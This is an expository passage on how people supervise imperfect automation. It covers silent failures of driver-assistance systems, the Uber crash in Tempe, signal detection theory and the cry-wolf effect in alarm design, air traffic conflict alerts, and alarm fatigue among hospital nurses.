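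The models that reproduced this delay resemble the one for pilots in the previous section, in which evidence adds up until it passes a threshold. Here the evidence is how quickly the car ahead grows in the driver's view. In one version, the evidence adds up more slowly when the automation is on. In the other, drivers discount any growth they would expect to see before the cruise control brakes. Both fit the pattern, so the experiment doesn't settle which is right. The second would explain how an attentive driver can watch a collision develop, because a car that is about to brake late looks at first the same as one that is not going to brake at all.

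In a 2018 test-track study by Victor and colleagues, participants supervised automation that drove a real car almost perfectly for 30 minutes behind another car. The car in front then swerved out of the lane to reveal a stationary dummy car or a rubbish bag, leaving participants a few seconds to react. The automation did not respond to the object and gave no warning. Pipkorn (2020) describes the same type of event.

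Of the 76 drivers who faced this test, 21 (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be between 19 and 39 percent. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and the drivers' own responsibility. Reminders kept some drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel but did not prevent these crashes. Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers who crashed had seen the object and expected the car to deal with it.

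A rubbish bag is a poor test of this, because a sensible driver might choose to run over one. But some drivers also hit the dummy car, which can't be explained the same way. The experiment was also closer to ordinary driving than the simulator studies were, because each driver experienced a single failure after a long stretch without one.

People can also look at something and not notice it. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2021) reviews evidence of drivers who pull out in front of a motorcycle after looking in its direction. An eye-tracking camera gives the same reading for a driver who looks at an obstacle without noticing it and one who notices it but is waiting for the car to brake. The first driver needs something to draw attention to the obstacle, while the second needs to learn that the car won't brake.

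### Showing drivers what the car has detected

The windscreen displays mentioned earlier can show drivers that the automation has missed a hazard, either because no box appears around it or because the planned path runs through it. Wang and colleagues divided 48 drivers into four groups of 12, which saw boxes, the planned path, both, or a plain windscreen. Half of each group drove by day and half by night.

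Each driver faced six silent failures on a simulated city route. In three, a hazard such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light was in plain view. In the other three, something hid the hazard at first, such as a parked car with a pedestrian behind it. Drivers had about ten seconds from the first visible clue to the collision.

The study design called for 288 events, but the published count includes 218. Drivers took over before the collision in 186 of these. The type of display made no statistically significant difference to whether drivers took over in time, but lighting and visibility mattered far more. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of taking over in time were about 15 times lower at night and nine times higher when the hazard was in plain view.

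The displays did change drivers' self-reports. Boxes raised self-rated situation awareness by 0.61 points, on a scale that apparently ran to 7, compared with a plain windscreen. The planned path raised trust by 15.5 points and the combined display raised it by 20.8. Trust scores averaged 46 across the experiment.

Wang and colleagues then used a path analysis, which splits the effect of each display into a part that works through awareness and a remainder. Adding the two parts together gives the overall effect:

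| Display | Through awareness | Remainder | Overall effect on taking over in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes around objects | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Planned path | 0.33 | −0.34 | −0.02 |
| Both | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

On this scale, an overall effect of 0.44 would raise a success rate of 80 percent to roughly 90 percent. The part of the effect that came through awareness was statistically significant for all three displays, while the remainder was not significant for any of them, so the researchers concluded that the displays help by making drivers more aware. But the estimates of the remainders are very imprecise, and for the planned path, including the remainder eliminates the estimated benefit. It would be worrying if drivers trusted the car more but caught its failures no more often. With 12 drivers per display, the experiment had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized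 effect, so it doesn't show that the planned path is useless. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a projected path improved responses to silent failures.

By making drivers more aware, the boxes also added time at takeover, but only about 0.17 seconds, or 2.4 metres at 50 kilometres an hour.

The timing of the questionnaire weakens the argument about awareness. Drivers filled it in after each event, when they already knew whether they had caught the failure, and someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may well rate their own awareness highly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome could have influenced the ratings. Their paper is also inconsistent about darkness, since the discussion describes higher awareness at night but the results show it 0.25 points lower.

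A success in this experiment meant turning the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressing the brake more than a tenth of the way. The simulator then paused and skipped the rest of the event, so nobody found out whether the driver would have avoided the hazard. The time needed to stop gives some idea. A car travelling at speed *v* that can slow down at a rate *a* must start braking at least

*v* ÷ (2 × *a*)

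seconds before it would reach the obstacle. At 50 kilometres an hour with hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, that is about 0.9 seconds. The average driver took over 1.1 seconds before the collision, with a wide spread, so some of the successes would probably have been crashes unless the driver steered clear.

A simulator also can't reproduce months of trouble-free commuting. These drivers had practised a silent failure beforehand and then encountered one every few minutes. A commuter who sees boxes around hundreds of correctly detected cars every day might stop looking at the boxes.

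### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. Although Uber aimed to build a car that needed no driver, the operator had the same job as the driver of a Level 2 car.

Louw and colleagues, writing before the investigation ended, attributed the crash to software that dismissed the pedestrian as a false detection. The NTSB's final report in 2019 gave a different sequence:

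| Seconds before impact | What the system did | Alert to the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected an object ahead | None |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Software changed its label several times, including "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | None |
| 1.2 | Software identified a bicycle in the car's path and began a one-second delay before any braking | None |
| 0.2 | Delay ended and the car prepared to slow down | A sound |

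Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict that she was walking into the car's path. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The sensors worked, and no self-test would have found a fault.

Uber had added the one-second delay because false detections were making its cars brake hard. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, and Uber limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared. By the formula above, it had to start braking 1.4 seconds before impact to stop in time. The software detected the danger at 1.2 seconds, slightly too late to stop, but braking at once would have cut the speed to below 20 miles per hour. Instead, the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

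The operator of the Uber test car was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor oversight of its operators and its lack of measures against complacency among the contributing factors. Uber had recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. A camera recorded the operator's face, but nothing alerted her when she looked away.

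An attentive operator might well have seen Herzberg in time. But an alert would have had to sound about 4.1 seconds before impact to give an average driver 2.7 seconds to react and enough time to stop the car. The radar had detected something by then, but the software had not yet identified it as a danger. To alert the operator that early, Uber would have had to sound an alert for any object whose classification kept changing, which would have caused many more false alarms.

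Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its system was driving. In simulations that Volvo ran for the investigators, the factory braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

### Whether attention alerts address silent failures

Since these crashes, regulators have concentrated on keeping drivers attentive. After a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers find better ways to measure driver engagement than sensing hands on the wheel. It has since called for a binding standard on driver monitoring, but it cannot impose one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates cars in the United States, has relied mainly on recalls and investigations. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen their attention alerts, and four months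 later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the changes were enough.

European rules are more specific. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's Regulation 171, in force since 2024, requires supervised driving systems to give escalating warnings when a driver stops watching the road, starting within about five seconds. A separate European Union rule, which has covered all new cars since July 2026, requires a warning when a driver looks away for 3.5 seconds at higher speeds. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for car buyers, marks down assistance systems that do a lot of the driving without keeping the driver engaged.

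All these alerts depend on the driver's behaviour, not on whether the automation is working. A University of Leeds report on driver attentiveness illustrates the difference with two Tesla messages: a takeover request caused by a technical limitation or failure, and a reminder to a driver whose hands have been off the wheel too long. In a silent failure, an attentive driver gets neither message.

Attention alerts can still help, because a driver who is looking away has little chance of catching a silent failure. As a rough estimate,

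share of failures caught = share of time looking × share of drivers who act when looking

Suppose that 72 percent of drivers act when looking at the road, as in the test by Victor and colleagues, and that those looking away always react too late. If alerts raise the time spent looking at the road from 70 to 95 percent, drivers catch 68 percent of failures instead of 50. The gain is worthwhile, but drivers who always watched the road would still miss 28 percent. The 28 percent figure comes from one staged event and will be lower for obvious hazards. It suggests that regulators should not assume that a driver who is watching the road is a reliable backup.

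Some official measures deal with the failure itself. In 2017, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers prevent drivers from using automation on roads it wasn't designed for, which would reduce silent failures whatever the driver is doing. Regulators have also begun to ask how much warning drivers get. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, after reports of cars running red lights. One question was whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond. Euro NCAP tests how a car responds when a sensor stops working, but the car can detect and announce that kind of failure.

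Automatic emergency braking helps even when the driver does nothing. NHTSA adopted a rule in 2024 that will require it on new cars and require it to brake for pedestrians in the dark. Like the tank's second sensor, it is a better backup if it shares few sensors and little software with the automation it backs up. The Volvo's factory system had its own sensors and software, so it could have detected Herzberg while Uber's software was still reclassifying her.

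## How false alarms change the response to true ones

Uber's one-second braking delay reduced unnecessary braking but slowed the response to a real hazard. Designers can calculate such trade-offs with signal detection theory, which grew out of radar research in the 1950s.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose the tank has two level sensors, and a monitor compares their readings once an hour and sounds an alarm if they differ by too much. When both sensors work, the difference averages zero, but slosh and electrical noise make it vary with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. When one sensor has drifted, the difference averages 4.4 points, with the same standard deviation. The bell curves for the two conditions overlap slightly, so a difference of 2 points could occur whether or not a sensor has drifted.

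The monitor's sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. Here it is 4.4. At zero, the monitor does no better than chance, and *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation on how people use imperfect alarms, describes a value of 5 as near perfect. The criterion is the difference at which the alarm sounds. Moving it reduces either misses or false alarms but increases the other. Reducing both requires a higher *d′*, which means better sensors or software.

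The best criterion depends on how common faults are and what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that a sensor has drifted at any given check. The alarm should sound when the expected cost of silence exceeds the expected cost of sounding, which happens when

(likelihood of this difference with a fault) ÷ (likelihood without one) > β

β = ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

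For two bell curves of equal width, this works out as

best criterion = *d′* ÷ 2 + ln(β) ÷ *d′*

If a sensor has drifted in one of every 1,000 checks, and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, β is about 1 and the best criterion is halfway between the peaks, at 2.2 points. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, the best criterion drops to 1.7 points. If it is 100 times as bad, the best criterion rises to 2.7 points.

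This formula assigns the same loss to every false alarm, such as ten minutes of the operator's time. If false alarms also make the operator slower to respond to the next true alarm, each one causes a greater loss, and the formula sets the criterion too low.

### Why most alarms can be false

With the criterion at 2.05 points, the monitor catches 99 percent of faults and gives a false alarm at 2 percent of normal checks. In 100,000 hourly checks, or about 11 years, a fault is present at only 100. The monitor catches 99 of these, but it also sounds at 1,998 of the 99,900 normal checks. The operator hears a false alarm about every two days and a true one about every six weeks.

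Bayes' rule gives the same result as a formula for the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true:

predictive value = *p* × *H* ÷ (*p* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *F*)

where *H* is the share of faults caught and *F* is the share of normal checks that set off the alarm. With the tank's figures,

0.001 × 0.99 ÷ (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 4.7 percent

Silence is far more informative than an alarm. The monitor stays silent at 97,903 checks, and only one of those has a fault, so the chance of a fault during silence is about 1 in 100,000.

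An operator who ignores this alarm when it sounds and assumes nothing is wrong when it is silent may be acting reasonably. Responding to the alarm is worthwhile only if the response does less than 4.7 percent of the harm it would prevent when the alarm is true. Checking another gauge easily meets that condition, but shutting down the factory might not.

Moving the criterion changes the figures like this:

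| Alarm sounds above | Faults caught | False alarms per 1,000 normal checks | Alarms that are true | Chance of a fault during silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 99.97% | 159 | 0.6% | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 2.05 points | 99% | 20 | 4.7% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 points | 92% | 1.3 | 41% | 1 in 12,000 |
| 4 points | 66% | 0.03 | 95% | 1 in 2,900 |

Operators can trust a silent alarm in every row, even when the monitor misses a third of the faults, because faults are so rare. When the alarm sounds, it ranges from almost always false to almost always true, depending on the row. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) points out that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low predictive value.

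People find it hard to work out from percentages how likely an alarm is to be true. In a 1998 study that Schuler describes, Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 physicians medical test results and asked how likely the patient was to have the disease. The physicians got the right answer in 10 percent of cases when the information was given as probabilities, and in 46 percent when it was given as counts of patients. Operators rarely do either calculation, and instead learn how often an alarm is true by responding to it.

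### Crying wolf

In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied how a false alarm affects people's reaction to the next one. He threatened people with an electric shock, cancelled it, and later threatened them again. They showed weaker physical signs of fear the second time. His experiments gave the cry-wolf effect its name. However, they measured fear, and an operator can feel calm about an alarm and still respond to it.

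Getty and colleagues varied the predictive value of a warning in the laboratory and found that people responded more slowly when more of the warnings were false.

Other experiments counted how many alarms people answered at all. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90 percent of participants answered roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10 percent answered all the alarms or none of them. According to Schuler, these people ignored the alarms when 25 percent were true and answered them when 75 percent were true.

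Matching looks like a sensible compromise, but it is usually a mistake. If three-quarters of alarms are true and both kinds of error cost the same, someone who answers every alarm is right 75 percent of the time. Someone who answers a random three-quarters is right only

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5 percent

of the time. With the tank alarm, matching would be disastrous. The operator would answer one alarm in 21 and leave about 95 percent of the detected faults alone. Matching makes more sense if the operator has some way to tell which alarms are likely to be true, because the ones that go unanswered are then mostly false.

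How people respond to frequent false alarms depends heavily on whether they can check them. In 2014 experiments summarised by Schuler, Manzey and colleagues had people supervise a simulated chemical plant while doing a second task. Between 10 and 90 percent of the alarms were true, depending on the group. When participants had no way to check, many of those who received mostly false alarms ignored nearly every alarm. They ignored far fewer when they could look up the true state of the plant, even if looking it up took more effort. When the second task became harder, people began ignoring alarms again.

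Most of the people who couldn't check the alarms went to one extreme or the other, which seems to contradict the 10 percent that Bliss and colleagues found. Part of the difference may arise because Manzey and colleagues called a strategy extreme if someone answered or ignored at least 90 percent of the alarms. A person who answered 92 percent of alarms when 90 percent were true would count as extreme, even though their response rate almost perfectly matched the rate of true alarms.

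Schuler pooled results from 22 publications in which people responded to imperfect alarms while doing another task. For every 10-point drop in the percentage of alarms that were true, the percentage that people acted on without checking fell by about 7 points, and the percentage that they checked rose by about 5. Checking became more common than acting without checking when fewer than about 70 percent of alarms were true. That threshold is rough because the figures for checking come from only three publications.

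False alarms don't always lead people to ignore true ones. If checking an alarm takes two seconds, the main harm is a short delay. The danger that an operator will ignore a true alarm is greatest when the operator is busy, or when checking means walking to the other end of the plant.

### Whether false alarms or misses do more harm

In 2001 the engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer reported an experiment in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*. Participants partly adjusted to how valid a warning was, but kept responding to warnings that carried no information. These warnings were especially hard to ignore when they were part of the display that participants were judging.

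Meyer suggested that trust in an alarm has two parts. Compliance is the tendency to act when the alarm sounds, and reliance is the tendency to assume all is well while it is silent. Ideally, compliance would depend only on how often alarms are true, and reliance only on how often silence is correct. False alarms would then reduce compliance without affecting reliance, and misses would do the reverse.

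In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that the researchers had made hard to read. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge left its permitted range and the student had to press a key. Some students had no help, while others had an aid that spoke the word "one" when it detected a failure.

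| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Students' mean response time | Students' *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 seconds | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 seconds | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 seconds | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 seconds | 2.61 |

One of the two imperfect aids gave false alarms, and 40 of its 72 alarms were true. The other was prone to misses, and 40 of its 72 silences were correct. Students who used the aid that gave false alarms were slower and less accurate than students with no aid, while those who used the miss-prone aid did about as well as the unaided students.

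Misses did not reduce compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alarms in 0.37 seconds, as fast as those with the perfect aid. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true one. They eventually agreed with 93 percent of its true alarms, so they were probably double-checking the gauge each time.

False alarms seemed to damage reliance as well. The aid that gave them never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge and concentrated on the joystick until they heard an alarm. But their steering error before any alarm or failure averaged 243 units, compared with 182 with the miss-prone aid and about 100 to 130 with a perfect aid or none. The difference between the two imperfect aids was not statistically significant, but the difference between the false-alarm-prone aid and the perfect aid was.

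An earlier experiment with simulated drones had a similar result. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked pilots' eyes in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms drew the pilots' gaze towards the gauges and away from other tasks.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and then stop trusting the aid altogether. A more ordinary possibility is that students checked the gauge in advance because the false-alarm-prone aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, and they could expect to need the gauge almost every time. The researchers doubt this because those students responded more slowly, not faster. But someone could prepare for an alarm and still take longer to decide whether to believe it.

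*Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) tested 68 participants who monitored drones with a collision-avoidance aid whose false alarms and misses were made equally noticeable. Trust fell by a similar amount with either kind of error. Compliance was higher with the miss-prone aid, and reliance was higher with the aid that gave false alarms. This fits Meyer's distinction and suggests that false alarms did more damage in earlier experiments partly because they were harder to overlook. False alarms could still have reduced reliance, but by less than misses did.

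Some results favour false alarms over misses. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots watch for conflicts with other aircraft while doing a tracking task. According to Schuler, pilots did better when the aid gave four false alarms for every miss than when it gave equal numbers of each. Gérard and Manzey found in 2010 that people reacted much more strongly to misses than to false alarms. In their simulated chemical plant, unchecked compliance fell by about a quarter when the share of true alarms dropped from 90 to 70 percent. Unchecked reliance fell by as much when the share of correct silences dropped only from 98 to 93 percent.

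These experiments had different results about which error is worse, but nearly all of them gave people plenty of experience with both failures and errors. The tank operator hears about 2,000 false alarms for each miss, and may never find out about the miss. Even if one miss damages trust more than one false alarm, the false alarms will affect that operator's behavior most.

### The 70 percent estimate

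If an aid is wrong often enough, people might do better without it. In 2007 Wickens and Dixon tried to find how reliable an aid must be to help. They took 35 results from 20 studies and plotted the gain or loss in performance with an imperfect aid against the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at about 70 percent reliability. Below that, people with the aid did worse than people working alone.

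According to Schuler, reliability explained 41 percent of the variation between results, so other factors also mattered a good deal. People also tended to protect their other task when the aid was poor. However, Wickens and Colcombe note that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than roughly 75 percent reliable, even when ignoring it would improve their performance.

Designers should be careful about using 70 percent as a minimum standard. Reliability here means the share of all alarms and silences that are correct. By that measure the tank alarm is 98 percent reliable, although 95 percent of its alarms are false. An alarm with a cut wire, which never sounds, would be 99.9 percent reliable, because there is no fault in 999 of every 1,000 checks. The 70 percent estimate makes sense only for experiments like that of Dixon and colleagues, where half the trials contained a failure.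 For rare failures, the predictive value and the share of failures caught are more useful, and a designer needs both.

### Conflict alerts in real air traffic control

An alarm warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft appear to be on course to pass too close to each other. Many of these conflict alerts are false, and investigators had partly blamed the cry-wolf effect for some collisions. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) therefore looked for the effect in operational records.

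The conference version of the research, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, describes 497 alerts, of which 47 percent were false. The researchers used radar tracks to determine whether an aircraft changed course, how quickly the controller acted, and whether the aircraft came too close. False alerts did not appear to dull the response to true ones. Control centres with more false alerts did not have more true alerts that went unanswered or were answered late, and they had no more losses of separation. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

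This is strong evidence because it comes from professionals responding to real alerts at work. But the conditions were favourable. Controllers watch the aircraft continuously, so they can judge an alert quickly, much like the people in Manzey's experiments who could look up the state of the plant. About half the alerts were true, compared with 4.7 percent for the tank. The comparison between centres also can't rule out other differences, such as more experienced staff at the centres with more false alerts.

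Some control centres have a much higher rate of false alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 short-term conflict alerts issued over 11 months by a system covering upper airspace in West Africa. Experts judged all but two of them false. A controller there has little reason to expect the next alert to be real, so the finding by Wickens and colleagues may not apply there.

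The kind of false alarm may matter too. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, tested collision warnings in a driving simulator. Random false alarms, which had no connection with any threat, reduced compliance. Unnecessary alarms, where the driver could see what set off the warning but didn't consider it dangerous, did not. An alert about two aircraft that came near each other but stayed safely apart would be unnecessary in this sense, because it would still show the controller that the system was tracking the right aircraft.

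### When catching more failures makes things worse

The following example is illustrative, with invented percentages. Let *A* be the share of failures that the system annunciates, *r* the share of those alarms that operators answer correctly, and *s* the share of silent failures that they notice unaided. Then

failures handled = *A* × *r* + (1 − *A*) × *s*

Suppose that a plant annunciates 90 percent of its failures, operators answer 95 percent of the true alarms, and they notice 30 percent of the failures that raise no alarm. The plant handles

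0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 88.5 percent

An engineer then makes the monitors more sensitive to small deviations, so that they catch 99 percent of failures. The extra false alarms cut the response to true alarms to 80 percent. Now the plant handles

0.99 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.30 = 79.5 percent

The share of unannunciated failures has dropped from 10 percent to 1 percent, but the share of failures that nobody deals with has risen from 11.5 percent to 20.5 percent. The system reported nearly all of the failures that now go unaddressed.

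The change to the monitors would make the plant safer only if operators kept answering more than about 89 percent of true alarms despite the false ones. If they answered fewer, it would make the plant more dangerous. If they behaved like the controllers in the radar study and kept answering 95 percent, the plant would handle 94.4 percent of failures, a clear improvement.

The assumed drop in response, from 95 to 80 percent, is not especially pessimistic. In the tank, lowering the criterion from 3 points to 2.05 raises the share of faults caught from 92 to 99 percent, but reduces the share of alarms that are true from 41 to 4.7 percent. If Schuler's pooled trend held at such low percentages, the share of alarms that people act on without checking would fall by about 27 points. Some people who no longer acted immediately would check the alarm instead of ignoring it, so correct responses should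 fall by less, provided they have time to check.

A plant can sometimes avoid the choice by fitting a better sensor or, if the failure leaves enough time, by delaying the alarm for a few minutes to filter out slosh. The engineer could also measure *r* during a trial period before making the new setting permanent. If there are few real failures, though, getting a reliable figure might take years or require staged failures.

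### Alarms that show how likely they are to be true

An alarm can also have more than one threshold. Suppose the tank monitor gives a soft chime when the sensors differ by more than 2.05 points and sounds a horn when they differ by more than 4. Researchers call this a likelihood alarm because its levels indicate how likely a fault is. The FAA's warnings, cautions and advisories instead rank alerts by urgency, which can be high even when detection is uncertain, as with an engine fire.

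The horn would sound for about two-thirds of the faults and would be true 95 percent of the time, so the operator could act on it at once. But with the clearest faults assigned to the horn, only about 1.6 percent of chimes would be true, compared with 4.7 percent for the single alarm. The operator would have even more reason to ignore the chime, which is the only signal for the remaining third of the faults. A two-level alarm therefore works best when faults worsen, so that the horn sounds after an ignored chime while there is still time to act, or when checking a chime takes only a few seconds.

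The experimental evidence on likelihood alarms is mixed. In 1988 Sorkin and colleagues tested them by having students use a joystick while monitoring numbers for a signal. Some alarms only sounded or stayed silent, while others showed one of four levels of likelihood. Schuler reports that the four-level alarms improved performance only when the joystick task was difficult. The experiment had roughly 8,000 trials but only six participants. In 2017 Fletcher and colleagues used a visual likelihood alarm in a simulated search for enemy submarines. It changed where people looked and how readily they reported a target, but did not make them better at telling targets from other objects.

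People also seem to make poor use of the extra information. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants received yes-or-no judgements from a fairly good aid (*d′* = 3), along with estimates of its certainty. The researchers compared each person's results with several models of combining two sources of evidence, ranging from perfectly efficient to very inefficient. Performance came close to the least efficient models, while pairs of people working together combined their judgements much better. Participants had apparently given the aid too little weight, even though they were shown its estimated certainty.

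A simpler approach is to tell operators in advance how often alarms are true. Wang and colleagues did this in 2009 with an aid for identifying friendly soldiers, and people who knew its predictive value relied on it more appropriately. Bagheri and Jamieson had less success in 2004 when they told people what share of failures the automation caught and what share of normal cases it judged correctly. An operator can't work out from these figures how likely a given alarm is to be true without also knowing how common failures are. In Schuler's experiments, participants who had likelihood information adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those who had to learn from experience. This small head start could matter more in a plant, where the tank's operator would need months to see even a handful of true alarms.

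Operators may also benefit from knowing what an aid takes into account. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave people an imperfect aid for avoiding collisions between simulated ships. When the instructions explained which features of the situation the aid used, people followed its advice more often and performed better. Such an explanation can be given even when real failures are too rare for anyone to calculate a reliable percentage.

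## Alarm fatigue in hospitals

Most experiments on false alarms last no more than a few hours, but a hospital nurse may hear false alarms every working day for decades. Patient monitors log each alarm and cameras can record when someone arrives, so much of the evidence on how people respond to alarms at work comes from hospitals.

Alarm fatigue is a slower or absent response to alarms after exposure to many that needed no action. The term became widely known after a patient died at a leading US hospital in 2010. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports that several low heart-rate alarms occurred before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue. Press reports added that somebody had switched off the monitor's most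 urgent alarm. The staff may have stopped noticing the remaining alarms, noticed and dismissed them, or been too far away to hear them.

### How a bedside monitor raises alarms

Drew and colleagues studied five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco. Five electrodes on each patient's chest gave the monitor seven views of the heartbeat, and other sensors measured blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. The monitor raised a limit alarm if a reading, such as a heart rate below 50 or above 130 beats per minute, stayed outside its permitted range for a few seconds. It raised a rhythm alarm if it detected an abnormal pattern of beats, and a technical alarm if an electrode came loose or the signal was noisy.

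Default alarm limits do not suit every patient. One patient had atrial fibrillation, a persistently irregular heartbeat, and an average heart rate of 130 to 135, at the upper limit. In six days the monitor generated 15,433 alarms for the high rate and 15,296 for the irregular rhythm, about 211 an hour in total. Nobody raised the limit or silenced the repeated rhythm alarms.

Movement also sets off alarms. Toothbrushing can produce a signal that looks like ventricular tachycardia, a fast and sometimes deadly heart rhythm. If the interference continues, the monitor suspends rhythm detection and sounds a foghorn tone. A real emergency would then raise no rhythm alarm, so a nurse who dismisses the tone as another technical alarm leaves the patient unprotected.

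Many alarms end before anyone could respond. One of the five units used an alarm for changes in the heart's electrical signal that can indicate a poor blood supply. These changes matter only if they last at least a minute, but 91 percent of the alarms were shorter. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) found that 87 percent of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less.

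Pumps, ventilators and other bedside equipment also sound alarms. Bridi, Louro and Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, counted 426 alarms during 40 hours in a Brazilian coronary unit, and 199 of them came from equipment other than the monitor.

### Alarm counts in intensive care

Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm for 461 consecutive patients in March 2013 and counted 2,558,760. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 were audible. The audible alarms averaged 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

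Four nurse researchers checked 12,671 audible heart-rhythm alarms against the stored signals and found that 88.8 percent were false. The share of false alarms ranged from 32 percent for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and pumps no blood, to 97 percent for one kind of slow heartbeat. It was 67 percent for asystole, in which the heart stops.

A single patient produced 5,725 of these alarms. Even if all of those were false, about 80 percent of the others were too.

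True alarms seldom meant that a patient needed treatment either. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, there were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia. In 12 of these, the episode lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 episodes were life-threatening.

Better software could have prevented many of the false alarms. In 91 percent of the false asystole alarms, a heartbeat was clearly visible on at least one lead, but the monitor did not make full use of that signal. Similarly, the autothrottle on Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 did not use an altimeter that was working.

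### Filming the response

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, in 20 sessions in intensive care and 20 on a general ward. They called an alarm actionable if it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 12.9 percent were actionable in intensive care and 1 percent on the ward.

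When a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room, the median time before the nurse came in or looked through a window or door was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward. The researchers compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours:

| Recent non-actionable alarms | Intensive care, observed median | Intensive care, model estimate | Ward, observed median | Ward, model estimate |
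|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 minutes | 2.8 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 minutes | 5.3 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 8.5 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The model's estimates of response time rise steadily with the number of recent alarms, but the observed medians on the ward do not. The ward groups differed in their slowest responses. After 80 or more recent alarms, a quarter of new alarms went unanswered for almost an hour or longer, compared with about 18 minutes or longer in the group with the fewest recent alarms. The highest group in intensive care contained only 27 alarms, so its figures are imprecise.

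The finding is a correlation, and the sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill the patients were. A nurse might also respond slowly to a patient with many alarms because she had been in the room a few minutes earlier.

The same group's second study, published in 2017, addressed some of these problems. MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues (2017), in *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Cost of Using Video to Evaluate Alarm Fatigue*, describe the method. The researchers filmed 100 children on one medical ward for 551 hours and captured 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 were actionable. This time a look at the central monitoring station also counted as a response. The adjusted median response time for the 38 nurses was 10.4 minutes, and several circumstances shortened it:

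| Circumstance | Median response | Median response otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a life-threatening heart rhythm | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| Nurse caring for only one patient | 3.5 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Nurse with less than a year's experience | 4.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Earlier alarm from the same patient needed intervention | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes |
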